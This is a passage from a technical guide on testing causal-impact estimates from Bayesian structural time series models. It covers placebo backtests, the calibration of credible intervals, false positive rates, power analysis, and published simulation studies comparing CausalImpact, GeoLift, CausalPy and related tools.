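Suppose the shop has three years of daily orders from before its November launch and wants to estimate the effect over the next four weeks. A backtest has four steps:

1. Choose placebo dates by a written rule, such as every fourth Monday, and skip any window in which the shop made another change.
2. For each date, fit the model only to earlier data, with the same priors, candidate controls and seasonal pattern as in the real analysis.
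3. Forecast the next 28 days, using the actual values of the control series.
4. Subtract the forecast from the actual orders, and record the daily errors, the total error and the credible interval for the total.

If the model needs at least a year of data, the other two years provide 26 separate four-week windows. The errors on these placebo windows are holdout errors, meaning errors on data that the analyst kept out of the fitting. The analyst can easily spoil the test accidentally by picking the control series that track orders best over all three years. The placebo windows have then already influenced the model, and the errors will look too small.

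The placebo window should be as long as the real post-period. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used synthetic controls to estimate how fact-checking notes on X affect the spread of false posts. As a placebo test, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour. Their main estimates cover 48 hours, which gives forecast errors far longer to build up. Cho forecasts only one period ahead in each placebo check and describes this as the least demanding horizon, so a good result does not guarantee accurate forecasts over longer horizons.

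### Small daily errors can add up

Forecasters often judge a model by its mean absolute error, which ignores whether each forecast was too high or too low. For an effect on total orders, the signed sum matters more. If $e_t$ is the actual figure minus the forecast on day $t$ of an $H$-day window, the two measures are

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}|e_t| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t.$$

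Suppose one model's forecast is 6 orders too low every day, and another's alternates daily between 15 too low and 15 too high. The first model's mean absolute error is 6 orders, about 4% of the shop's daily orders, and the second's is 15. But over 28 days the first model's total is 168 orders too low, half the effect of the new page, while the second model's errors cancel exactly.

One-day-ahead forecast errors can be even more misleading, because each new day's data correct the next forecast. If orders are rising by half an order a day, the earlier local-level model, which gives today's figure a weight of about 10%, lags behind and forecasts the next day 5 orders too low on average. That is hard to notice when daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. In a four-week forecast the level stays flat while orders keep rising, so the error starts at 5 orders and grows by half an order a day.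 It adds up to 329 orders, almost exactly the size of the real effect, even though nothing changed on the test date.

The bsts software compares models by their one-step prediction errors. Scott plots the running total of absolute errors, which shows when a model predicted poorly as well as its overall accuracy. In his example of American unemployment claims, the total for a model without Google searches rose faster than usual during the spike near 2009, while the totals for the models with searches grew at their usual rate. Scott notes in *Compare bsts models* that these errors are in-sample unless the user sets a cut-off date, so by default the plot includes errors on data used to fit the model. The plot is a good way to find a bad week in the pre-period, but it doesn't measure the error in a four-week total.

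### How wide the interval should be

The credible interval should match the errors that a backtest finds. For a local-level model, the spread of the total has a simple formula. A change in the level on the first day of the window affects all $H$ days, a change on the second affects $H-1$ days, and so on, so the first change enters the total $H$ times and the last only once. The changes are independent, so their variances add up with weights $H^2, (H-1)^2, \dots, 1$. Before allowing for uncertainty about the parameters and the starting level, the variance of the total is

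$$H\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\mu^2\,\frac{H(H+1)(2H+1)}{6}.$$

The first term is daily noise, which partly cancels out, and the second is drift, which accumulates. This table gives the standard deviation of the total when the noise is 0.1. All figures are in standard deviations of the daily metric.

| Length of window | Drift of 0.01 a day | Drift of 0.1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3 | 1.2 |
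| 28 days | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 56 days | 2.6 | 24.5 |

The two drift values are CausalImpact's default prior guess and the value that its manual calls safer. The second value makes the interval only about 40% wider for a single day ahead, but more than eight times as wide for a 28-day total. For the shop, the 28-day figures are about 21 and 176 orders.

A backtest can help the analyst choose between them. If the 26 placebo totals have a standard deviation of about 90 orders, the smaller drift makes the intervals much too narrow and the larger makes them much too wide. A drift of about 0.05 would give intervals of roughly the right width. The analyst should also check windows of different lengths, since Brodersen and colleagues want intervals to widen enough to keep the same coverage in longer campaigns. *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* (2020)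 reports simulations in which the intervals of a model without a trend component did not widen, and their coverage fell below 89%.

### Counting false positives

The true effect on a placebo date is zero, so an interval misses it exactly when the interval excludes zero. Coverage and the false positive rate therefore add to 100%. Suppose 5 of the shop's 26 intervals exclude zero. Coverage is then 81% and the false positive rate is 19%. With correct 95% intervals and independent windows, five or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time, so the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. But 26 windows are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 7% to 39%.

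In these tests, analysts should count the intervals that exclude zero, not the one-sided p-values from CausalImpact. The package reports the smaller of the two tail probabilities, so counting p-values below 5% will flag about 10% of placebo windows even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, use Bayes' rule to work out how much such results should change an analyst's mind. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a placebo test fails if the assumptions hold, and $p_1$ the chance that it fails if they are wrong in some specified way. After $x$ failures in $n$ independent tests, the odds that the assumptions hold are

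$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{p_0^x(1-p_0)^{n-x}}{p_1^x(1-p_1)^{n-x}}.$$

Suppose the false positive rate of the shop's intervals is either 5%, as intended, or 15%. A single placebo date that passes multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by only $0.95/0.85 \approx 1.12$, because a model with a 15% rate would usually pass too. One failure in 26 tests multiplies those odds by about 5, and five failures in 26 divide them by more than 20.

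Published studies often rely on far fewer dates. Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues checked a model of British unemployment on one randomly chosen date before the Covid-19 pandemic. The interval included zero. They took this as additional assurance that the effect they had found was real, but by the calculation above it provides very little. Eggers and colleagues say that researchers tend to present a pass as validation even when the test had little chance of detecting a problem. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) gives the same warning and treats the placebo test as a test of equivalence, like the tests for comparing a forecast with an A/B result.

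Coverage can also be good on average but bad in particular conditions. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 on nine kinds of simulated series. The model's 80% intervals contained the outcome between 80% and 83% of the time on average, whatever the length of the series, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. The shop has the same problem on a small scale, because its launch was in November and its 26 windows include only two Novembers.

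Intervals can reach high coverage by being too wide. In the same study, a sudden break in a series inflated the other methods' variance estimates so much that their 80% intervals covered at least 97% of outcomes. An interval score accounts for both width and coverage by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width, so lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the usual penalty is 40 times the distance between the interval and the true value. An interval 400 orders wide that contains the true value scores 400, while one that is 100 orders wide and misses by 10 scores 500.

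### Overlapping windows

The shop could start a placebo window on every day of the two years, which would give 701 windows instead of 26. But neighbouring windows would share 27 of their 28 days, so their errors would be nearly the same. A postal strike lasting one week would affect 34 windows. If all 34 intervals excluded zero as a result, that single event would produce a false positive rate of about 5%. Starting windows more often makes the result depend less on where they begin, but it adds little new information. The margin of error should therefore reflect roughly 26 independent windows at best. Even windows that don't overlap are not entirely independent, because the model is fitted to much of the same data each time.

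The problem is worse with short histories. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) had only six untreated units, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/7, or 14%. It added seven placebo dates and pooled all 13 placebo results, which lowered the minimum to 1/14, or 7%. But the dates are one quarter apart and the windows are much longer, so even the first and last windows overlap, and the seven tests provide far less evidence than seven independent tests would.

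This study ranks the real effect among placebo effects. The test assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the results would be equally likely if there were no effect. The real window would then have a 1 in 27 chance of showing the largest of the shop's 27 errors. Van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, show that such tests give too many or too few false positives when errors depend strongly on those just before them. Grouping neighbouring periods into blocks reduces this problem but leaves fewer results to rank.

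### Placebo units

For another placebo test, the shop could keep the launch date and run the same analysis on each sister site that still had the old page, as Brodersen and colleagues did with untreated regions in Google's advertising study. The home market cannot be a control for these sites, because the new page affected it.

The advantage over placebo dates is that the test covers the same weeks as the launch. If a strike across all markets upsets the model, the sister sites will show large false effects too. The usual p-value is

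$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of placebo units and $r$ is the number whose result is at least as extreme as the real one. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses this formula to test whether people began to say certain words more often, with other words as placebos. With 100 placebo words, the smallest possible p-value is about 1%, but with 10 it is 9%, so no effect could reach the usual 5% level, however large. The study ranks each word by its error after the release relative to its error before, because a word that the model never fitted well would have a large gap anyway.

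Placebo units can also supply an interval. If $\hat g$ is the estimate for the treated unit, and $q_{2.5}$ and $q_{97.5}$ cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of placebo effects, the interval runs from $\hat g - q_{97.5}$ to $\hat g - q_{2.5}$. If the shop estimates 330 orders and 95% of the placebo effects, scaled to the size of the home market, lie between $-150$ and 250, the interval for the new page is 80 to 480. It extends further below the estimate than above it because the placebo errors tended to be positive. The method works only if the sister sites are about as hard to forecast as the home market.

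### Residuals, priors and controls

Plots of the pre-period errors can show why a model fails its backtest. Large errors every Monday suggest a missing day-of-week pattern. If today's error helps to predict tomorrow's, the model has left out something that persists from day to day, and the interval for the total will be too narrow. If the correlation between errors is 0.3 one day apart, 0.09 two days apart and so on, an interval that assumes independent noise should be about a third wider. The check takes minutes, but one-day-ahead errors that look random can still hide a slow trend like the one that added up to 329 orders.

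The analyst should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, starting with the prior on the drift. On simulated series with no effect, *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) reported false positives in 73% of datasets with CausalImpact's default prior, and in 20% with a prior scaled to each series.

A simple check on the control series is to re-estimate the effect with each one left out in turn. If the estimate falls from 330 orders to 120 without a particular sister site, the result depends on whether that site was free of spillover and unusual events in November. A stable estimate is reassuring only if the controls don't share a problem. For example, ten search terms about the same industry may all fail to reflect the same change in the home market.

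If an analyst tries 20 models and keeps the one with the best placebo results, some of that model's success will be luck. The *Practical Guide* describes placebo tests as immune to overfitting because they use data that the model has not seen. In one of its examples, a method called matrix completion fitted the pre-period well but failed the placebo test. Choosing a model by its placebo results removes this protection. The shop could choose a model on the first 16 windows and test it on the last 10.

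### Power analysis from past data

A model with few false positives may still miss effects large enough to matter. To check, the analyst can multiply the actual orders in each placebo window by 1.03, which adds a known lift of 3%, and count how often the interval excludes zero. This keeps the awkward features of real data, such as holidays and sudden changes in demand.

Suppose the errors in the shop's four-week totals are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 150 orders, and the intervals correctly extend 294 orders to each side. A 7.5% lift, or 330 orders, would then be significant 59% of the time, and a 3% lift only 14% of the time. The lift would have to be about 9.5% to have an 80% chance of being significant. A backtest before the launch would have shown that the forecast was too imprecise for the effect the shop hoped to find.

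Hayward and Hu ran a power analysis at Calm to decide how long to test search advertisements. They wanted to detect a 3% difference in web traffic between two American states, and simulated 1,000 tests for each of several lengths. They found that four weeks was too short, recommended at least six, and considered eight more reliable.

Their published code, though, generates the simulated weeks by continuing each state's traffic along a straight line that rises by 5% and adding random noise, instead of drawing them from past data. Because the code uses the absolute value of the noise, the noise raises traffic in both states by about 4% on average, which is more than the 3% effect. If the model attributed only half of that jump to the control state, the other 2% would look like an effect of the advertisements. Running the same code with the effect set to zero would show how often this happens,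 but Hayward and Hu report no false positive rate. Without one, power is hard to interpret, because a method that always finds an effect has a power of 100%.

They also warn that a longer test eventually adds more noise than signal. The formula for the variance of the total shows when. If the daily effect is constant, the total effect grows in proportion to $H$, while the standard deviation from drift grows roughly as $H^{1.5}$. The effect is easiest to detect when

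$$H \approx \sqrt{3}\,\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_\mu}.$$

With noise of 10 orders and a drift of 1 order a day, this gives about 17 days. After that, each extra day makes the effect slightly harder to detect, whereas extra time normally helps in an A/B test with new visitors arriving every day.

### Turning placebo errors into a benchmark

Counting false positives shows that a model's intervals are too narrow, but not how wide they should be. *Placebo-in-time and falsification*, a tutorial for the open-source Python package CausalPy, estimates the size of typical placebo errors and compares the real effect with them. It uses a hierarchical model like the one used earlier to derive a correction from past A/B tests, but with placebo windows in place of the tests. Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the windows' true errors.

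The example is a minimum carbon price that Britain introduced for power stations in April 2013. The tutorial fits a flexible trend model, not BSTS, to annual carbon dioxide emissions from coal and forecasts what would have happened without the policy. From 2013 to 2018, emissions were 416 million tonnes below the forecast in total, and the credible interval excluded zero comfortably. The tutorial then repeats the analysis for three randomly chosen earlier years:

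| Placebo year | Estimated effect (million tonnes) | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | +206 | 14 |
| 2003 | +30 | 11 |
| 2008 | −159 | 9 |

All three 95% intervals exclude zero, so all three tests gave false positives. The hierarchical model estimates $\tau$ at 242 million tonnes, about 20 times the standard deviations in the table. Given placebo errors of that size, the probability that the real effect lies outside the normal range is 0.865, below the required 0.95. CausalPy therefore labels the effect "not supported", although the original interval made it look certain.

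The benchmark is rough because three errors are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the errors are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the sample's. The placebo analyses also had less data than the real one. The 1998 forecast used only eight annual figures, from years when coal emissions were falling steeply, while the 2013 forecast used 23. The placebo errors may therefore be larger than the error in the 2013 forecast.

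The CausalPy tutorial also tests related series. If power stations switched from coal to gas, emissions from gas should have risen. They were 193 million tonnes above the forecast, and because the placebo errors for gas were much smaller, this effect passed with a probability of 0.988. Total emissions were only 46 million tonnes below their forecast, which was not significant. The tutorial treats this as further support for a switch between fuels, but the test was too weak to provide it. If coal emissions fell by 416 million tonnes and gas emissions rose by 193 million, the total should have fallen by 223 million, all else being equal. With a $\tau$ of 361 for total emissions, that fall would not have been significant either.

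The same approach can give a false positive rate before a launch. One analysis of a 2024 promotion by the fast-food chain Wendy's used monthly Google searches for seven other chains as a synthetic control. None of the seven series tracked searches for Wendy's closely. In four two-month placebo windows, the estimated effects ranged from about $-4.7$ to $+4.2$ points on the search index. Under the hierarchical model, the error in a new placebo window had a mean of $-1.2$ and a standard deviation of 6.3.

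The analysis then simulated an analyst who declares an effect only if there is a 95% probability that it is larger than 2.5 points in one direction. This rule is stricter than requiring an interval to exclude zero, but the analyst still declared an effect in 40.8% of simulations where the promotion had none. Where the promotion raised searches by the expected amount, mostly between 5 and 25 points, the analyst declared an effect in 90.1% of simulations.

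The real estimate was 14.5 points, with a 95% interval from 12.3 to 16.6. Subtracting the average placebo error and basing the interval on the placebo spread would widen it to about 3 to 28. The promotion probably did increase searches, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the original interval implies. The 40.8% applies to this synthetic control and these weak controls and is not a general false positive rate for BSTS. Four windows are also too few to estimate it precisely.

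### Twitter's latency study

Twitter used several of these checks when it moved whole countries to faster servers and estimated the effect on revenue and use of the service with CausalImpact. The controls were the same metrics in other countries. The team had more than a year of data from before the switch but only about a month from after it, because the war in Ukraine would have distorted a longer comparison. The team first checked whether the service had become faster for typical users and for the slowest 5%, and stopped the analysis in countries where it had not.

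To choose a model, the team compared the candidates' cumulative one-step errors in the pre-period and picked the simplest candidate, which used earlier values of the control series. It then ran an A/A test, which compares the old version with itself, and examined plots of the residuals and their autocorrelation. These checks can reveal a missing pattern or a model that shows effects even when nothing changed. But the team chose the model using errors one day ahead, while the study needed forecasts for a month.

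In later rounds, some of the results were odd because the faster service appeared to have significantly reduced some metrics. The team tried other time periods, added metrics for smaller groups of customers, and looked for outside events and for countries with too few customers. According to Twitter, these steps either corrected the results or suggested an explanation.

Investigating surprising results is sensible, but investigating only those results biases the conclusions. If analysts choose new dates after an unexpected fall but not after an expected rise, they will remove more false falls than false rises. Some odd results are also to be expected, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives one false positive on average across 20 combinations of country and metric. Running the same model on many placebo dates would have shown how often it produced significant falls when the servers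 had not changed.

One country's network later slowed down again, and the team tried to test whether the effect reversed, but the pre-period was too short. Twitter lists cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data left out of the fitting, as a possible improvement. It also leaves a comparison of BSTS with difference-in-differences and synthetic control for future work. Agreement between the three methods would not have proved the estimates right, because all three use other countries to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

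### Problems that begin with the launch

A model can pass every placebo test and still be wrong about the launch. If a rival closes on the day the new page goes live and the shop gains 100 orders as a result, no earlier window contains that event, so the backtest can't detect it. Cho therefore thinks placebo checks can disprove the assumptions but not confirm them. The checks can also miss a disturbance that began before the launch, because the model may treat it as part of the normal pattern. Placebo units in the same weeks help detect events that affect every market, but not a closure that affects only the home market.

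Placebo dates also differ from launch dates in how they are chosen. If the shop launched the new page because orders had slumped, randomly chosen dates will mostly follow normal months and won't show the error that arises when orders recover on their own. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of whether people search the web more after a chatbot answers them. People tend to be active online in short bursts, so searches often follow an answer that didn't cause them. Fake answers inserted at times when nothing had happened reproduced about 75% of the apparent increase. Most of the increase disappeared when the study compared real answers with moments that followed similar recent activity. In simulations with no true effect, a placebo audit could not detect the problem when the timing depended on recent history that the matching ignored.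 The shop can reduce this risk by choosing placebo dates that follow similar slumps, if its history contains enough of them.

Spillover into the control series begins only at the launch, so it is also absent from every placebo window. The analyst can look for it by forecasting the sister site's series from the other sites and checking for a jump at the launch date. If the new page raised orders by the same percentage at every site, this check would also miss the spillover.

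## Simulations in which the true effect is known

On a placebo date, the true effect is zero and the analyst can use only the observed data. In a simulation, the analyst generates the data, and so can compare estimates with a true effect of any size thousands of times. The drawback is that the analyst's choices also determine how well the model suits the data. Across published simulations, the coverage of CausalImpact's 95% intervals ranges from 100% to less than 1%.

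### The 2015 simulations

Brodersen and colleagues created daily series for a campaign that starts on 1 January 2014, with a year of data before the start and six months after it. Each series followed the equation

$$y_t = \beta_{1,t}\,z_{1,t} + \beta_{2,t}\,z_{2,t} + \mu_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The control series $z_1$ and $z_2$ are smooth waves that repeat every 90 and 360 days. Their coefficients start at 1 and take a random step each day with a standard deviation of 0.01. The level $\mu_t$ also takes a random step each day, and both this step and the daily noise $\varepsilon_t$ have a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulations used lifts $e$ of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, with 256 datasets for each, and multiplied every value after the start of the effect by $1+e$. An effect counted as found if the 95% interval for the cumulative effect excluded zero.

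The model detected about 10% of lifts of 1% or less, little better than the 5% expected by chance, but it detected a lift of 25% in most cases. Small lifts are hard to detect mainly because the level drifts in daily steps that are as large as the noise and accumulate for six months. By the interval-width formula, drift alone gives the average level over that time a standard deviation of about 0.78, nearly eight times that of the daily noise. The model would be able to detect smaller effects if the series drifted less or the campaign were shorter.

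Coverage was close to 95% for the effect on a single day, whatever the length of the campaign. With 256 datasets, the margin of error is about 2.7 points. The estimates became less accurate as the campaign went on, but the intervals widened to match.

Coverage near 95% shows only that the method works when its model of the data is correct. The fitted model had the same structure as the process that generated the data, with a drifting level, two drifting coefficients and independent noise. The controls were also ideal, because they were waves with no noise of their own. Under these conditions, coverage far from 95% would have pointed to badly chosen priors or a fault in the algorithm.

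The simulation of a sudden change 90 days into the campaign, where accuracy fell sharply, breaks this condition. The paper's text says that the daily steps in the regression coefficients tripled from 0.01 to 0.03, but the figure caption says that the steps in the *level* tripled. If the waves have a height of 1, tripling the steps in the coefficients would increase the forecast error at the end of June by only a few percent, because nearly all of that error comes from the level, while tripling the steps in the level would more than double it. The sharp loss of accuracy therefore fits the caption better.

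### Recast's comparison of four tools

Recast's *Geo-experiment Simulation Study* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Recast sells marketing measurement, so it has a commercial interest in how advertisers judge the free alternatives, but it published its code for others to check. The study compared four open-source tools: CausalImpact, CausalPy, Google's Matched Markets and Meta's GeoLift. GeoLift builds a synthetic control, corrects it with a regression and tests the result against other blocks of days.

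Each simulated dataset contains daily sales in one treated market and 20 control markets, for 90 days before a campaign and 15 days after it starts. All markets grow by 0.1% of their starting size each day and share a day-of-week pattern. Each market also has its own daily noise of about 21%, some of which carries over to the next day. The campaign either raises sales in the treated market by 7.5% or has no effect. Recast also tested three variations of this baseline: a treated market five times larger, nine controls instead of 20, and 30 days of data before the campaign instead of 90. It ran four tools on 1,000 datasets for each combination of setup and effect, for a total of 32,000 fits.

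| Scenario | Tool | Bias (points) | Coverage | False positives | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | CausalImpact | +3.82 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| | GeoLift | +0.22 | 92.2% | 4.6% | 91.3% |
| Large treated market | CausalImpact | +3.96 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| | GeoLift | +3.22 | 93.6% | 4.2% | 91.0% |
| Nine controls | CausalImpact | +4.21 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
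| | GeoLift | +1.03 | 92.5% | 4.9% | 89.3% |
| 30-day pre-period | CausalImpact | +1.87 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 47.8% |
| | GeoLift | −0.39 | 95.1% | 3.3% | 95.7% |

In the baseline, CausalImpact detected 62% of the real effects and GeoLift detected fewer than 9%, but CausalImpact's lead comes from intervals that are too narrow and centred too high. The published rates are enough to separate these two faults. If the estimates are normally distributed, the baseline rates are consistent with a standard deviation of about 7.3 points and intervals that extend about 9 points to each side, when they should extend about 14. Removing the upward bias alone would lower the false positive rate only to about 22%, so the narrow intervals cause most of the false positives.

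The same calculation is more favourable to GeoLift. An unbiased method with as much spread as GeoLift and correct intervals would detect a 7.5% lift only about 18% of the time. GeoLift detects it less often than this, but most of its misses occur because the data are too noisy for an effect of this size.

The scenario with a large treated market adds little evidence about CausalImpact, because the package rescales every series before fitting. The intervals became five times as wide in units of sales, but the other results hardly changed.

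Recast also misreads its false positive rates when it says that, with a short pre-period, about one in four declared wins is probably noise. The rate is the share of campaigns with no effect that the tool declares wins. The share of wins that are false depends on how many campaigns work. If half the campaigns had no effect and half had a lift of 7.5%, 36% of CausalImpact's wins in that scenario would be false.

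The developers of the Python package mlsynth independently checked part of the study, as described on the package's *GEOX* documentation page. They rebuilt the procedure for generating the data and ran their own version of GeoLift's method on 120 datasets per setting. They found false positive rates of 3.3% to 6.7% and detected 5% to 18% of real effects, close to the original results. They did not rerun CausalImpact.

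### Possible causes of the upward bias

CausalImpact overstated the lift by the same amount whether or not the campaign worked, so its forecast of the outcome without the campaign was too low. Recast's appendix describes a model with a local level and a day-of-week pattern but no slope, run in version 1.4.1 with 2,000 draws. It lists no change to the prior on the level's drift, which would leave it at the default of 0.01 standard deviations a day.

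The bias probably comes from sales growth. In the baseline, sales without the campaign are on average 5.0% higher in the test period than in the pre-period. A forecast that ignored this growth would be 4.8% below the counterfactual, giving a false lift of 4.8 points. With a 30-day pre-period, there is less growth to miss, and the false lift would be 2.2 points. The actual biases of 3.82 and 1.87 points suggest that the model captures only a small part of the growth.

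Shrunken coefficients could explain why the controls did not supply the rest. The prior directly shrinks them too weakly to matter much, but noise in the controls shrinks them too. Over 90 days, growth moves a control market by about 2.5% around its average, while daily noise is 21%. After the model accounts for day-of-week patterns, growth makes up less than 2% of a control's remaining variation, so a regression on one control would recover less than 2% of the shared growth. Averaging all 20 controls would cancel much of the noise and recover about a fifth, but CausalImpact's prior sets the expected number of relevant controls at only three.

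The results for Google's Matched Markets support this explanation. That tool applies the time-based regression of Kerman and colleagues to the control total, without a drifting level or a choice among controls. Its bias is upward too. For such a regression, the share of the shared movement that the slope recovers is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $V_{\text{shared}}$ is the variance that growth and the day-of-week pattern give the control total, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of its noise, both relative to the total's size. With the same noise in every market and allowance for their unequal sizes, the baseline values are about 0.0048 and 0.0032. The slope then recovers about 61% of the growth and misses 39% of the 4.8 points, or 1.9. The table compares this calculation with the observed biases, all in percentage points.

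| | Baseline | Nine controls | 30-day pre-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias if the forecast ignored growth | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| CausalImpact | +3.82 | +4.21 | +1.87 |
| Matched Markets, calculated | +1.9 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| Matched Markets, observed | +2.01 | +3.30 | +1.03 |
| CausalPy | −1.00 | −0.57 | −1.05 |

Recast ran CausalPy on rescaled data. CausalPy gives the controls positive weights that sum to one, so the weights cannot all shrink together. Its estimates have a small downward bias.

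The drift prior may explain why CausalImpact's bias is larger than that of the simple regression. A level that adapts quickly could follow the growth even if the controls were useless. At the default of 0.01, though, the level is close to a plain average of all 90 days and, without help from the controls, would produce a bias of about 4.5 points. At 0.1, which the manual recommends when in doubt, the last ten days or so would count most and the bias would be about 1.5 points. If this explanation is right, the default stops the level from correcting a bias that has another cause.

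The noise model is a less likely cause of the bias. The simulated noise is skewed, with more large positive deviations than negative ones, which raises average sales by about 2%. But this happens both before and after the launch, so the increases should cancel. The carry-over of noise from one day to the next pushes estimates up as often as down. This carry-over helps to explain the narrow intervals, since a model that assumes independent noise needs intervals about a third wider for data like these. The default prior on $R^2$ narrows them further. If the model actually explains about 10% of the variation, the prior makes it understate the noise variance by more than a quarter.

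None of this proves what causes the bias. Anyone with the published code could test the explanation by setting the growth to zero, loosening the drift prior to 0.1, and removing the noise from the controls, one change at a time. If the bias persisted without growth, the whole explanation would be wrong.

### Why coverage fell from 95% to 72%

| | 2015 simulations | Four-tool study, baseline |
|---|---|---|
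| Pre-period | 365 days | 90 days |
| Controls | Two smooth waves without noise | 20 markets with noise of about 21% a day |
| Movement the controls miss | A drifting level, as the model assumes | Steady growth, with no slope in the model |
| Noise | Independent from day to day | Partly carries over |
| Prior guess for the drift | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.01, if left at the default |
| Coverage measured for | The effect on one day | The average effect over 15 days |

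Nearly every difference favours the 2015 simulations, including the last. Daily noise can hide a bias that is visible in an average over many days. If noise is 21% a day and the forecast is 3.8% too low, a correctly sized interval for a single day still contains the true effect almost 95% of the time. Averaging over 15 days partly cancels the noise but leaves the bias. A company that wants to know a launch's total effect should therefore give little weight to good daily coverage.

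The two studies also test different things, because Brodersen and colleagues chose a model to suit their data, while Recast ran the package largely as a busy analyst might. An analyst who plotted the sales and noticed the growth could have added a slope or loosened the prior. The 72% figure applies to that combination of data and settings, and BSTS models could do much better or worse with others.

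### Simulations by other researchers

The appendix to *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* tests CausalImpact without control series, on 40 points before an intervention and 20 after it. The default drift prior produced false positives in 73% of datasets, compared with 20% for a prior scaled to each series. Depending on the scenario, the intervals for the overall effect contained the true effect 19% to 27% of the time with the default prior and 79% to 86% with the scaled one.

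The failure was this large because the default assumes almost no drift, while the level of the overall series moves by about 0.30 at every step. That is nearly as large as the series' noise, which is only about 0.33 because the series averages nine others. Scaling the prior did not fully solve the problem, because 40 points are too few to estimate the drift well. For 12% to 17% of the overall series, the estimate fell to the minimum that the researchers allowed, which was the default itself. Their own model detected an overall effect in only 2.3% of the datasets without one, but they had simulated the data to follow a random walk like the one in their model.

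A longer pre-period does not always improve coverage. Cho forecast 12 months of simulated data from pre-periods of 12 to 120 months, with 500 datasets at each length and no control series. CausalImpact's coverage dropped below 95% at intermediate lengths and then recovered. Cho's own method, Gaussian process regression, weighs many smooth curves that fit the past and widens its intervals where the curves diverge. Its coverage stayed at or above 95% at every length. Only one of the three kinds of data came from the same type of model as Cho's method. The two methods differed more in coverage than in the accuracy of their estimates.

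An unrelated event in the pre-period can do far more damage than a short history. Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, study cases like a law that takes effect while the Covid-19 pandemic is still affecting the data. They simulated 39 periods, with an unrelated shock at period 20 and the intervention at period 30, and ran 500 datasets per setting. When the shock's strength was set to zero, CausalImpact's coverage was between 94.5% and 97%. In the eight settings with a nonzero shock, coverage ranged from 0.4% to 100% and was below 50% in three.

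The lowest coverage, 0.4%, occurred when the series had a lasting jump and the intervention had no effect. Because the true effect was zero, this means a false positive rate of 99.6%. The same jump combined with a real effect gave 100% coverage, so the size of the shock alone does not determine the result, and findings from any one setting may not hold in others.

Stockton and colleagues propose fitting several models, each with a different shape for the earlier shock, and weighting them by how well they predict later data from the pre-period. This method had about 88% coverage in the setting where CausalImpact had 0.4%, but there one of the candidate models had the correct shape. In another setting, where none of them did, coverage fell to about 36% or 42%, depending on the version of the method. A shop whose pre-period includes a rival's closure could use this approach, but it would have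 to guess roughly how the closure affected orders over time.

### Modelling several series together

A company that launches in several places can also model them together. *Bayesian Method for Causal Inference in Spatially-Correlated Multivariate Time Series* (Ning, Ghosal and Thomas, 2019) extends BSTS to neighbouring stores whose sales are correlated. Its simulation covers five stores over 100 days, with a campaign in the last 20 days. The campaign had no effect at one store, and its effects at the others grew over time. Two of the ten available control stores helped to predict sales.

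They compared a slope that drifts freely with a stationary slope, which tends to return to a long-run value. They also fitted the stationary version to each store separately. The table gives the estimated average effects and their 95% credible intervals.

| True effect | Free slope, stores together | Stationary slope, stores together | Stationary slope, each store alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 (−4.42 to 4.43) | 0.29 (−1.44 to 2.00) | 0.17 (−2.20 to 2.47) |
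| 1.06 | 0.64 (−3.99 to 5.30) | 1.07 (−0.65 to 2.78) | 1.03 (−1.37 to 3.47) |
| 2.12 | 1.22 (−3.76 to 5.97) | 2.27 (0.40 to 4.01) | 2.16 (−0.37 to 4.48) |
| 3.18 | 2.83 (−1.79 to 7.58) | 3.16 (1.50 to 4.86) | 3.20 (0.82 to 5.75) |
| 4.23 | 4.25 (−0.25 to 8.77) | 4.25 (2.52 to 5.90) | 4.08 (1.56 to 6.49) |

The model detected none of the four real effects with a free slope, and three with a stationary slope and the stores modelled together. Modelling the stores together made the intervals about a quarter narrower than modelling each alone, which was enough to detect the effect of 2.12. The stationary slope narrowed the intervals more, by over 60%. It suited these data because the simulated trend also returned to its average. For sales that keep growing or settle at a new level, the narrow intervals could be badly wrong.

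The weakest effect remained undetected, both here and in ten repeat simulations, so Ning and colleagues propose comparing underlying trends instead. They fit the model once to the observed sales and once to simulated counterfactual sales, then measure the distance between the two distributions of the trend. This removes daily noise and seasonality from the comparison. They count a distance as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances between 30 simulated counterfactuals.

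The new comparison detected the weakest effect in all ten repeats. However, the paper gives no false positive rate for the repeats, so the gain in power is hard to judge. The comparison also measures a distance between two distributions rather than a number of sales, so its result cannot be compared with the lift from an A/B test.

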